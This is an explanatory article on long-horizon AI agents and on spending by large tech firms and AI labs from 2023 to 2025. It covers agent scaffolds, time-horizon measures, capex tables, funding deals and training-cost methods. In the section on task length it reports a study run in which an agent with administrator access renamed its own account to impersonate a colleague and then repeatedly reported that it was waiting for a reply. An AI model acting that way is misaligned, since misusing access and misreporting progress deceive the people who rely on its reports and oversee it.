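# Long-horizon AI agents and the investment behind them, 2023 to 2025

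## What a long-horizon agent is, and what counts as AI investment

A long-horizon AI agent is a computer system, built around a language model, that works through a task of many linked steps without a person directing each one. At the start of 2023 most people knew language models as chatbots, which answered one question at a time. By the end of 2025 Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, one of the strongest models, could succeed about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person nearly five hours, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI models can do. From 2023 to 2025 the largest technology companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and chips, much of it to train and run such models.

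People who write about long-horizon agents and AI investment use "long" for at least three different quantities and "investment" for at least four. Confusing these quantities can make an agent look far more independent than it is, or a company's budget look many times larger than it is.

### Fixing a failing test

A language model is a neural network, which is a very large set of numbers called weights. A developer tunes the weights on enormous amounts of text until the model continues text well. The model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. On its own it can only turn text into more text, so it cannot open a file or run a program.

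Anthropic's developer documentation shows how ordinary software closes that gap. A programmer types an instruction to fix the failing tests in auth.ts, a code file. (Tests are short programs that check whether other code does what it should.) The software around the model sends it a prompt containing the instruction, some standing rules and a list of available tools, such as running a command or editing a file. The model outputs a request to run the tests. The software runs them, adds the result (three failures) to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. The model then outputs a request to read the faulty code and its tests, and the software fetches both files. On the third pass, the model outputs an edit to auth.ts and a command to run the tests again, and all three succeed. On the fourth, it outputs a sentence reporting the fix. The software stops because this output contains no tool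 request.

An agent is an AI model that works in a loop, in which it chooses an action, uses a tool, reads the result and continues until it stops. The scaffold, which many engineers call the "harness", is the software that runs the loop, supplies the tools and manages what the model can see. Rival companies have settled on much the same design, and *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes nearly identical steps inside OpenAI's coding agent, Codex.

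The scaffold also manages the length of the prompt. In Codex, it resends the whole history on every pass, so the prompt keeps growing. Every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can handle in one call, and the scaffold replaces older material with a summary before the window fills up. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in a session may be lost when this happens. If a programmer says at the start to leave the database alone, that rule could be missing from the prompt an hour later. The scaffold can also cap the money spent or the number of passes (a limit of two would have ended the test fix before the edit), and it can require a person's approval before a tool runs.

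Definitions of "agent" differ. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the word only for systems that act "with little to no human oversight". Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, barely meets that definition at its default settings, which require the user to approve each action. The loop is a better test, because users can change the oversight setting. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers, use "agent" only for the part that picks the next action, and exclude the scaffold. They separate the two because the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better scaffold. Claims about what a model can do as an agent therefore apply to the model and scaffold together.

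### Human time, running time and number of steps

The length of a task can mean the time a person would need for it, the time the agent runs, or the number of steps. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which these measures differed widely. An agent in a simulated software company had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find a code repository, then copy the repository and start a server. The agent, which was logged into the company chat as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and for the remaining 81 turns reported that it was still waiting for a reply.

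That run lasted 22 minutes and took 98 actions, only two of which changed anything outside the agent: the new account name and the misdirected message. The run was long by step count, but a person would probably have needed a few minutes for the same task, plus however long Alex took to answer.

Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, largely because they take fewer actions. They often write the code in one go and have less to look up. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced METR's time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* as the time people, rather than agents, typically take for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate.

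METR's five-hour figure for Opus 4.5 measures the difficulty of tasks in a setting where nobody interrupts the model, though readers often take it to mean that the model works alone for five hours. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports how long Claude Code runs between a user's instruction and the next stop. The median is about 45 seconds, and only one stretch in a thousand lasts longer than about 42 minutes. These data don't contradict METR's figure, because in daily use people interrupt the agent and it pauses to ask questions. METR's figure is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

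Step counts can also mislead, because engineers do not agree on what a "turn" is. In Anthropic's developer documentation, a turn is one pass through the loop, so the test fix took four. Bolin uses the word for everything from instruction to final answer, which would make the same job one turn. An agent can also take far more steps than a task needs. Wang and colleagues note that repeated failures can turn a twenty-operation task into eighty operations. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) therefore counts the fewest effective actions an ideal agent would need to finish. By that count, a simple task does not become long-horizon because an agent spends 50 actions failing at it.

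A long-horizon task is one whose success depends on many linked steps, and the word "linked" carries most of the definition. METR's own illustration is a thousand one-hour maths problems, which make up a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could split them. Debugging a complex system is different, because each repair exposes a new fault that only makes sense to someone who remembers what came before. Links of this kind also carry mistakes forward. In 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the original error typically entered less than a fifth of the way through, and the visible failure came much later. (An AI model did the labelling, so the exact fractions deserve some caution.)

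Context window size is a separate matter, as Chen and colleagues point out. A scaffold that summarises well can let a model with a small window complete a long task. Even a very large window doesn't guarantee that a model will retain anything from one session to the next.

Task length is usually measured by how long a person takes to do the task, mainly because that time does not increase when an agent works inefficiently. The measurement does depend on who is timed: METR uses skilled people who are new to the code, and someone who works on that code every day would often be quicker.

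### Doubling time

Time horizons have grown roughly exponentially, and the handiest way to describe exponential growth is by its doubling time, the time in which a quantity doubles. If that time is d days, the quantity doubles 365/d times in a year and so grows by a yearly factor of

2^(365/d)

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reports that time horizon has doubled every seven months across frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at a given date) released since 2019, with a possible speed-up to every four months in 2024. Doubling every seven months multiplies the time horizon by about 3.3 a year, and doubling every four months multiplies it by 8.

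After two years, agents would handle tasks about 11 times longer at the slower rate and 64 times longer at the faster one, though the doubling times differ by three months. The formula only restates a growth rate and is not evidence that the rate will hold.

### Training compute and inference compute

In AI, "compute" means both computation and the machines that do it. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to make a model. Inference compute is the computation a trained model uses each time it runs.

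The first and most compute-intensive stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review with more than 100 independent experts on its writing team. A single answer takes almost no compute by comparison, but an agent uses more because it calls the model repeatedly. Fixing one test took four calls to the model, and Bolin mentions that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it returns to the user. Developers have also found that models do better when they generate more intermediate reasoning before they answer, which also uses more inference compute.

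Company accounts do not neatly separate research spending from inference. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, of which $2.38 billion went on serving paying customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that training, research and internal use took at least $5.93 billion. Internal use means staff running Claude for their own work, so part of that spending is inference.

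### Four sums that people call investment

Capital expenditure, or capex, is what a company spends on long-lasting assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment. A developer's research and computing costs are what a firm like OpenAI or Anthropic pays in a year to employ researchers and to train and run its models, largely on machines that other companies own. Money raised is what investors give a company, usually in exchange for a share of it. Announced plans are promises to buy or build in future years, and only some are binding.

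For 2023 to 2025, "hundreds of billions" refers to capital expenditure, mainly by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft, rather than the cost of developing a model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that companies are investing hundreds of billions of dollars in infrastructure, while developing one leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions, roughly a thousandth as much.

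Anthropic's finances are a convenient check on the other sums because the company disclosed them in October 2026 in *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its first sale of shares to the public. Its 2025 revenue was $4.6 billion, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books*. Its operating loss that year was more than $8 billion, according to Almazora (2026) in *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*. Together, these figures imply running costs of somewhat over $12 billion, far below hundreds of billions.

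Money raised is a poor guide to money spent. By the commentator Mowshowitz's reading in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. Headline losses are a poor guide too. In 2025 Anthropic booked a $34.3 billion non-cash charge, several times its operating loss, because its rising valuation made certain notes more valuable to the investors who held them.

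Announced plans produce the largest figures and deserve the most suspicion. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* gives two estimates of Anthropic's future computing bill. Reuters reported at least $518 billion over a decade, about 80% of it payable whether or not Anthropic uses the machines. MarketWatch reached up to $807 billion by adding arrangements with different terms, including spending that may never happen. Neither figure measures money spent by 2025.

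Adding the four sums counts the same dollars several times. Amazon and Google both invest in Anthropic and sell it computing power. Suppose Amazon invests $5 billion in Anthropic, Anthropic signs a contract to rent $5 billion worth of Amazon's computers and later pays the bill, and Amazon spends $5 billion on a data centre to fulfil the contract. Adding the investment, the contract, the payment and the construction spending gives $20 billion of AI investment, although the only thing built is one $5 billion data centre.

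Safety research is the work of making AI systems behave as intended, testing them for dangerous abilities and overseeing them. It moves more slowly than any of this spending. If a researcher needs a year to work out how one generation of agents fails, the newest agents can handle tasks three to eight times as long by the time the findings arrive, at the growth rates above. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the same dilemma for governments, which risk making ineffective or harmful rules if they act early and leaving people exposed if they wait for proof. The question for 2023 to 2025 is whether safety research could keep pace with what this money and these techniques produced.

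## Data-centre spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft

Alphabet (the owner of Google), Amazon, Meta (the owner of Facebook) and Microsoft spent between $360 billion and $410 billion on long-lived assets in 2025, about two and a half times as much as in 2023. Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft rent much of their computing capacity to other firms, which is called cloud computing, while Meta builds mainly for its own apps. Analysts often call the four companies "hyperscalers".

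| Capital expenditure, $ billion | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 32 | 53 | 91 |
| Amazon | 53 | 83 | 132 |
| Meta | 28 | 39 | 72 |
| Microsoft, financial year to June | 28 | 44 | 65 |
| Microsoft, rough calendar year | 36 | 55 | 90 |
| All four, rough calendar year | 150 | 230 | 385 |

The companies measure this spending slightly differently. Alphabet reports its cash payments for property and equipment, as does Amazon (2026). Amazon's figure here does not subtract the $3.5 billion it received in 2025 from property sales and incentives. Meta (2026) also includes repayments on finance leases, which are long rentals that accountants treat much like purchases on credit. Those repayments came to $2.5 billion in 2025.

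Microsoft's financial year ends in June, so its 2025 figure excludes the second half of that year, when spending was rising fast. Microsoft spent $51.4 billion more in the year to June 2026 than in the year before (Microsoft, 2026), for a total of about $116 billion. The calendar-year row averages neighbouring financial years, and its 2025 figure is probably slightly too high because the increase was accelerating.

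### Why published totals disagree

CNBC's count for 2024, republished by GDN Online (2025), is $230 billion, the same as the table. *Big Tech will spend nearly $700 billion on AI this year*, a Fortune article by Goldman (2026), gives just over $200 billion for 2024 and about $410 billion for 2025. A chart from the asset manager Vanguard, *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)*, shows $154 billion for 2023, $241 billion for 2024 and $416 billion for 2025.

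Vanguard's chart does not list the companies it covers. Its totals are higher than the table's by about $4 billion for 2023 and about $11 billion for 2024, possibly because it includes a smaller fifth company such as Oracle.

Leases probably explain most of the gap in 2025. For the four companies to reach $410 billion, Microsoft would have to account for about $115 billion, rather than the $90 billion in the table. Directions on Microsoft (2025), a firm that analyses the company, reports headline capital expenditure of $24.2 billion for April to June 2025, mostly on data-centre leases, servers and chips. Microsoft's cash payments averaged about $16 billion a quarter in that financial year.

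Capital expenditure excludes some rentals. Amazon paid $15 billion on ordinary operating leases in 2025, some of it presumably for warehouses. In June 2026 Microsoft owed $443.5 billion in future lease payments, nearly four times what it had paid for property and equipment in the previous twelve months. A company that rents a data centre may use as many chips as one that builds its own, but it will report lower capital expenditure.

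### How much of the money is for AI

Amazon's total also includes spending on warehouses, robots and satellites. The company attributes the growth in its spending "primarily" to AI. Net of proceeds from asset sales and incentives, that growth was $50.7 billion in 2025, so AI accounts for more than $25 billion of it if "primarily" means over half. The explanation does not cover the other $80 billion or so that Amazon spent that year.

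A crude estimate for all four companies assumes that, without the AI boom, they would have kept spending at their 2023 level of about $150 billion a year. On that assumption, AI accounted for about $235 billion, or roughly 60%, of their 2025 spending. The true share could be higher, because the companies were already buying AI chips in 2023, or lower, because their ordinary cloud business would have grown anyway.

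Outsiders cannot do much better, because one machine can do several jobs and the companies do not publish a full breakdown. For example, Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2026) reports that the company had just doubled the number of GPUs (graphics processing units, the chips that do much of the world's AI computation) it uses to train a model for ranking advertisements. That is AI, but it has little to do with long-horizon agents. Microsoft used to indicate how much of its Azure cloud revenue came from AI, but Directions on Microsoft noticed that it stopped in mid-2025 without giving a reason.

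The split between training models, running them and ordinary cloud business is even less clear. The best clue is from Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* (2026), where the finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, said she expected just over half of the company's machine-learning capacity in 2026 to go to its cloud business. The rest is for Google DeepMind, its AI laboratory, and for products such as search and advertising.

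Even that figure shows only who gets the machines, not what they use them for. A cloud customer may be training its own model. Anthropic trains Claude on Project Rainier, an Amazon cluster with more than 500,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips, and chips of the same type handle most of the inference on Bedrock, the service through which Amazon's customers use models. Amazon reports both as cloud business. S&P Global's *Hyperscaler earnings quarterly* (2026) treats training as the main use of AI data centres today and forecasts that inference will overtake it by the end of the decade, but none of the four companies publishes a split between the two that could confirm this.

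### From dollars to computing capacity

Most of Alphabet's capital expenditure in 2025 went on technical infrastructure. Ashkenazi said that about 60% of this infrastructure spending was on servers and about 40% on data centres and networking equipment.

Most of the server money goes on chips. A single Nvidia GPU costs up to $40,000, according to Goldman, and a server with eight of them costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. The remaining $40 pays for the buildings, their power and cooling equipment, and the cables and switches that let thousands of chips exchange data. Without fast connections, the chips would be idle much of the time, waiting for data.

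Computing capacity becomes available well after a company decides to build it. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told investors in February 2026 that closing the gap between supply and demand that year depended on what the company had done in earlier years. A large budget for 2026 is therefore a poor guide to how much computation developers could use that year.

The cost also reaches profits late, because depreciation spreads the price of an asset over its useful life. Suppose Alphabet's servers last five years and everything else lasts 40, as a building might. Each $100 of spending then reduces profits by $12 a year for the $60 spent on servers and $1 a year for the $40 spent on the rest. The true charge is higher, since networking equipment wears out sooner than buildings. If better chips make the servers worthless after three years, the server charge rises to $20 a year. In 2025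 Alphabet paid $91.4 billion for property and equipment but recorded $21.1 billion of depreciation, up 38% on the year before, so much of the cost has yet to be deducted from its reported profits.

Companies increasingly describe capacity by the electric power it draws. S&P Global gives a capital cost of $25 billion to $30 billion per gigawatt for a data centre that runs AI models, and a gigawatt is about enough for 750,000 American homes. Amazon spent $39.5 billion in the last quarter of 2025, which converts to

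39.5 / 30 ≈ 1.3 gigawatts, or 39.5 / 25 ≈ 1.6 gigawatts

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said the company added at least a gigawatt of capacity in that quarter, so the conversion gives roughly the right figure. The match is partly luck, because some of the $39.5 billion went on warehouses and on sites that will open later, and Amazon had paid for much of the new capacity in earlier quarters.

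The price per gigawatt leaves out application-specific chips, which companies design for a narrow range of computations and which tend to cost more up front than GPUs. This omission matters for Amazon, which relies heavily on chips of its own design. The price also excludes running costs such as electricity, and it may not hold for long, since Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, expects the cost per gigawatt to fall significantly. The amount of computation a gigawatt supports also changes, because newer chips do more with the same power.

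### The largest clusters and the limits on building

A cluster is a group of chips wired together to work on one job, such as training a model. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) uses data on 500 clusters from 2019 to 2025. The computing performance of the leading clusters doubled every nine months, while their power needs and hardware costs doubled every year. Performance therefore grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year, and performance per watt and per dollar of hardware rose by roughly a quarter a year.

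The largest cluster identified in March 2025 was Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, which had 200,000 chips and needed about 300 megawatts. By September 2026, the research institute Epoch AI ranked its successor, Colossus 2, first at about 946 megawatts in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. If the two measurements are comparable, the record tripled in eighteen months, slightly faster than the earlier trend.

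A company outside the big four holds the record for size. The big four spread their money over many sites, and Microsoft alone had more than 400 data centres by mid-2025. Rankings also depend on the measure. In February 2026 Amazon called Project Rainier the world's largest operational AI cluster based on its number of chips, but half a million weaker chips can do less computing than fewer powerful ones.

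S&P Global considers power the main constraint on further growth. A finished data centre cannot run until the local grid can supply it, and the analysts note that electricity customers are already opposing the new demand. When an investor asked Pichai what worried him most, he named power, land and supply chains. Memory is another weak point, because AI chips sit idle when data does not reach them quickly enough. Amazon listed volatile supplies of memory chips among the risks to its 2026 results.

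These limits have lasted longer than some executives expected. The cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft fell short of analysts' forecasts in late 2024, partly because of shortages. Early in 2025, Jassy predicted that the constraints would start to ease in the second half of the year. In February 2026, Pichai still expected Alphabet to be short of capacity all year.

### Spending in 2026

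The four companies have repeatedly spent more than they budgeted. In early 2025 they planned to spend up to $320 billion between them that year. Alphabet planned $75 billion and spent $91 billion; Meta planned $60 billion to $65 billion and spent $72 billion. Analysts' forecasts have also been too low. They expected Alphabet to spend $119.5 billion in 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Alphabet Plans Record Spending in Race to Win AI Customers* (2026), but the company announced plans to spend up to $185 billion.

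Amazon, Alphabet and Meta raised their 2026 spending plans during the year. Amazon's plan rose from about $200 billion to about $220 billion by July, according to Fortune's *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year* (2026). Alphabet raised its plan to between $195 billion and $205 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Alphabet's stock sinks after it bumps up AI infrastructure spending yet again* (2026). Meta's forecast range rose from $115–135 billion at the start of the year to $130–145 billion by its second-quarter results (Meta, 2026). These three plans add up to about $560 billion, far more than all four companies spent in 2025. Vanguard's chart shows $777 billion for 2026 and more than $1 trillion in every year from 2027 to 2030, though the later figures are analysts' forecasts.

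### Whether the companies are building too much

Critics worry that the companies are building data centres faster than paying demand will grow. Until recently, the companies could cover most of the cost from their own profits, so a mistake would have hurt shareholders and few others. Their spare cash is now shrinking. Amazon's free cash flow, the cash its business generates minus its capital expenditure, fell from $38.2 billion in 2024 to $11.2 billion in 2025. Amazon (2026) reported $1.2 billion for the twelve months to March 2026.

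Borrowing has risen along with spending. During 2025, Alphabet's long-term debt rose from $10.9 billion to $46.5 billion, and Meta's roughly doubled to $58.7 billion. Meta is also setting up new ownership structures for some of its large sites and has told investors that it may eventually owe more than it holds in cash. Microsoft's contracts require it to pay $242 billion in the year to June 2027, compared with the $183 billion in cash that its operations generated the year before. Most of these payments are due regardless of customer demand, but Microsoft expects to cover them with its cash, income and access to lenders.

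Some of the demand also comes from customers that the suppliers finance, as Amazon does with Anthropic. In the first quarter of 2026, Amazon recorded a pre-tax gain of $16.8 billion on its Anthropic stake and total net income of $30.3 billion. If investors lost confidence in Anthropic, Amazon could lose a large paper gain and a large customer at the same time.

The spending is riskier because chips age quickly. Railway and telecoms companies that overbuilt in earlier booms left track and cable that others used for decades. A data-centre building may last as long, but Alphabet spends most of its infrastructure money on servers, which lose value as soon as much better ones come out.

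The companies reply that they cannot build fast enough for the customers they already have. Google's cloud revenue in the last quarter of 2025 was 48% higher than a year earlier, and Amazon's was 24% higher. Microsoft says Azure's revenue rose 34% to more than $75 billion in the year to June 2025. The operating margin of Google's cloud business also rose, from 17.5% to 30% in a year. This is better evidence of demand than sales growth, because a company can increase sales by renting out machines at a loss. However, Ashkenazi expected depreciation to grow faster in 2026, which could reduce that margin.

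The companies also point to their backlogs, the contracts customers have signed for services they have not yet received. Google's cloud backlog more than doubled in a year to $240 billion. Microsoft's was $368 billion in mid-2025, and CRN's *Microsoft Q4 2025* (2025) reports that the company expected about 35% of it to become revenue within twelve months. The value of a backlog depends on whether the customers can pay. Anthropic's computing commitments over the coming decade, for example, are more than a hundred times its 2025 revenue, and it can honour them only if its sales keep growing very quickly or investors keep funding it.

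So far the evidence supports the companies' claims about demand, since the shortage has lasted longer than Jassy forecast. The evidence on returns is weaker. S&P Global's analysts report that the market cannot yet connect AI spending with appreciable profits, although the companies describe gains in their own businesses. Amazon's shoppers, for example, are 60% more likely to buy when they use its AI assistant, though people who consult the assistant may already have been more likely to buy. With a five-year life, servers bought in 2026 have until about 2031 to earn back their cost, and for most of that time they will compete with newer machines that the same companies plan to buy.

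## What OpenAI and Anthropic raised and spent

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing from companies that own data centres, and from 2023 to 2025 revenue from customers covered only part of the cost. Over those three years Anthropic took in about $5.0 billion in revenue and spent about $16.6 billion running the company. Investors paid most of the difference, and some of those investors also supplied the computers.

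### Money paid and money pledged

A funding announcement usually gives the most an investor might pay. Some of the money arrives at once, some in stages, and some only if conditions are met.

| Date | Deal | Announced | Paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | Microsoft in OpenAI | $10 billion, by press accounts | $11.6 billion of a $13 billion total by September 2025 |
| September 2023 and November 2024 | Amazon in Anthropic | $4 billion each time | $8 billion by the end of 2025 |
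| October 2023 | Google in Anthropic | up to $2 billion | $500 million at once, the rest over time |
| October 2024 | OpenAI funding round | $6.6 billion | at closing |
| March 2025 | OpenAI round led by SoftBank | up to $40 billion | in stages, to December 2025 |
| March 2025 | Anthropic funding round | $3.5 billion | at closing |
| September 2025 | Anthropic funding round | $13 billion | at closing |

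SoftBank, a Japanese investment company, could have cut the $40 billion round to $20 billion if OpenAI had not reorganised its corporate structure by the end of 2025. OpenAI finished the reorganisation in October, and SoftBank paid its last instalment in December.

Amazon's $8 billion took the form of convertible notes, which are loans that can turn into shares. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, from the newsletter capefearadvisors, traces that sum to Amazon's quarterly report, so it is money paid rather than promised. By October 2026 Amazon had invested at least $13 billion and agreed to invest up to $20 billion more, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO*, and Google had committed up to $40 billion.

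Investments often came with cloud contracts. When Amazon first invested in Anthropic, Anthropic made Amazon its main cloud provider. In November 2025 Microsoft and Nvidia promised to invest up to a combined $15 billion in Anthropic, which promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. That autumn OpenAI agreed to buy $250 billion of computing from Microsoft, $38 billion from Amazon over seven years and, by press accounts, $300 billion from Oracle over about five years. OpenAI, whose 2025 revenue was about $13 billion, had total commitments of about $1.4 trillion over eight years, according to its chief executive, Sam Altman.

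Anthropic was more cautious at first. Its minimum purchase commitments rose from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion six months later, Tom's Hardware reports. Even among signed contracts, larger ones are not always more binding. Anthropic's agreement with SpaceX is worth up to $120.5 billion, but either side can end it on 90 days' notice once the initial periods run out in early 2027. Under its agreement with Amazon, Anthropic must pay at least $110 billion however little it uses.

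### The Stargate announcement

On 21 January 2025 OpenAI, SoftBank, Oracle and MGX, an investment fund from Abu Dhabi, announced a joint company to build data centres for OpenAI in the United States. OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) puts the planned investment at $500 billion over four years, with $100 billion to be deployed "immediately". The $500 billion was more than twice what Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together spent on long-lived assets in 2024.

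The $500 billion was the amount the partners intended to invest, and the announcement did not say how much cash each had put in. Musk, whose own AI company competes with OpenAI, said the next day that the partners did not have the money.

By September 2025 part of Stargate's first site, in Abilene, Texas, was running, and OpenAI reported plans for nearly seven gigawatts of capacity and more than $400 billion of investment over three years. Much of that spending falls to partners such as Oracle, which build the sites and then charge OpenAI to use them. Hardly any of Stargate's $500 billion was an OpenAI expense in 2025. The $500 billion also can't be added to OpenAI's cloud contracts, because the Oracle contract is part of Stargate and would be counted twice.

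### Estimating the cost of a training run

Developers rarely publish what a training run costs, so outsiders estimate it from the hardware. The standard method comes from *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024), which estimates the training costs of 41 models released between 2015 and 2023.

Cottier and colleagues start with the price of a chip. They multiply it by about 1.64 to include the rest of the server, then by 1.23 to include the network that joins the servers, which brings the cost of a $15,000 chip to about $30,000. A training run lasts only a few months and the chips remain useful afterwards, so their estimate for a run includes only the value the chips lose during it, which is called the amortised cost.

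As newer chips come out, the amount of computation a dollar buys rises by 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, or about 38%, so a chip that has been on the market for t years is worth

value at start = purchase price × 10^(−0.14 × t)

After one year that is 72% of the purchase price. The cost of the run is then

hardware cost ≈ value at start × (chip-hours / 8,760) × 0.32

Chip-hours are the number of chips multiplied by the hours each one runs, and a year has 8,760 hours. The 0.32 is the share of its value a chip loses per year at that rate of progress (0.14 multiplied by the natural logarithm of 10).

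Suppose a developer trains a model for 90 days on 10,000 of these $30,000 chips, a year after they came out. Each chip is worth about $21,700 at the start, and the run takes 21.6 million chip-hours. The formula gives a hardware cost of about $17 million. If each chip draws one kilowatt, including cooling, and electricity costs eight cents per kilowatt-hour, energy adds $1.7 million. Buying the chips would have cost $300 million.

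For GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, the method gives $40 million for hardware and energy, compared with $800 million to buy the machines. The $40 million is closer to what the training run used up, while the $800 million is what a newcomer without any chips would have needed.

A simpler method multiplies chip-hours by the price of renting a chip in the cloud. It gives results about twice as high on average, partly because rental prices include the owner's profit. Cottier and colleagues prefer the amortised figure because large developers negotiate prices below the public ones. That figure leaves out the data-centre building and the cost of acquiring training data.

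Costs grew at nearly the same rate under either method. The amortised cost of the largest training runs grew by a factor of 2.4 a year from 2016 (90% confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9). At that rate, the most expensive run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted in April 2024 that a single run would cost close to $1 billion that year.

Staff are the other large cost. For four models, Cottier and colleagues estimated the pay of everyone who worked on the research and the cost of computing, including experiments and failed attempts. Counting shares given to employees, pay made up 29% to 49% of the total, hardware 47% to 64%, and energy no more than 6%. The pay figures are rough because the researchers inferred them from lists of contributors, with 284 names for GPT-4 and 941 for Google's Gemini Ultra, and had to guess how much of each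 person's time went on the model.

More recent estimates are roughly in line with the trend. Epoch AI, where several of the study's authors work, put the cost of training Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, at about $490 million. Growth of 2.4 times a year from GPT-4's $40 million would have given about $310 million by then. Different methods of pricing computing could easily explain the gap. The billion-dollar run that Amodei expected in 2024 does not seem to have happened on schedule, at least by this kind of accounting.

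### OpenAI's computing bill in 2024

The cost of one training run is a small part of what a developer spends on computing. Epoch AI's *Most of OpenAI's 2024 compute went to experiments* (2025) estimates that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024. About $2 billion went to inference, mostly to answer ChatGPT users. The other $5 billion went to research and development, including less than $1 billion for the final training runs of the models OpenAI released. GPT-4.5, the largest of these models, accounted for roughly $400 million.

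Most of the remaining research money paid for small runs that tested ideas before larger ones, runs that failed, and models that OpenAI never released. These estimates are uncertain because the totals come from press reports and OpenAI has not published how long GPT-4.5 trained or on how many chips. But even if the figure for GPT-4.5 is wrong by a factor of two, OpenAI's research computing cost at least five times as much as its final training runs.

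Cottier and colleagues found a smaller multiple for GPT-4. Hardware for its whole development cost $90 million, a little over twice the cost of the final run. They counted only the work that led to that model, whereas Epoch AI counted everything OpenAI's researchers ran in a year, including work towards future models. The broader count is the better guide to the cost of staying at the frontier, because a company needs earlier experiments to decide what to train.

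Anthropic divided its computing more evenly between research and paying customers in early 2025. Tom's Hardware estimated that it spent at most 44% of its computing bill on serving those customers in the first half of the year. A year later the share was at most 27%, even though revenue had grown fourteenfold, because research used so much of the new capacity.

### What DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million covers

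In December 2024 DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released DeepSeek-V3, a model that performed about as well as leading American models. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a training cost of $5.576 million. A month later DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and V3's low training cost became famous. On 27 January 2025, six days after the Stargate announcement, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value as investors wondered whether AI still needed so many chips.

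The $5.576 million is a rental-price estimate of the kind described above:

2.788 million chip-hours × $2 per hour = $5.576 million

DeepSeek trained the model on its own cluster of 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version of Nvidia's chip made for the Chinese market, so the $2 rental price is an assumption. At $30,000 per chip, the price in the earlier example, the cluster would have cost about $60 million to buy.

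According to the technical report, the figure excludes earlier research and experiments on the model's design, methods and data. It also leaves out salaries and the training that turned V3 into R1. Nobody outside DeepSeek knows what these cost. If DeepSeek had spent as much on experiments relative to its final run as OpenAI did in 2024, its research computing would have cost at least $28 million, but a smaller company with fewer chips may have experimented less.

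DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million covers only its final training run at rental prices, whereas the billions that OpenAI spends in a year cover an entire research programme. The fair comparison is with another model's final run, also at rental prices. If GPT-4's cost doubles when priced this way, as is usual, it comes to about $80 million, some fourteen times as much as DeepSeek-V3's.

That is still a large saving, and most of it has a plain explanation. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at six operations for each active weight and each token of training text. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion weights, but it uses only 37 billion of them for any one token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

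6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is about six times higher than DeepSeek's $5.6 million. DeepSeek also had better chips than OpenAI had used in 2022, and almost two more years of published research to learn from. Its figure shows that the cost of reaching a given level of ability was falling quickly, but it is weak evidence of what it costs to reach a new level.

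### Training compute up to Grok 4 and GPT-5

Frontier developers mostly used the savings to train larger models. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train and Grok 4 about 5 × 10^26, a 25-fold increase in 28 months, or about fourfold a year. Neither OpenAI nor xAI has published its own number, so these estimates rest on what is known about their chips and how long they ran. Compute grew faster than cost because each dollar bought more of it every year.

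OpenAI probably used less compute to train GPT-5, released in August 2025, than to train GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), Epoch AI attributes this to a change in how OpenAI trained its models. Until 2024, the first stage of training, on general text, took nearly all the compute. OpenAI then found that the later stages, which work on how a model reasons and answers, improved it far more per dollar, so it could get better results from a smaller base model than from repeating GPT-4.5.

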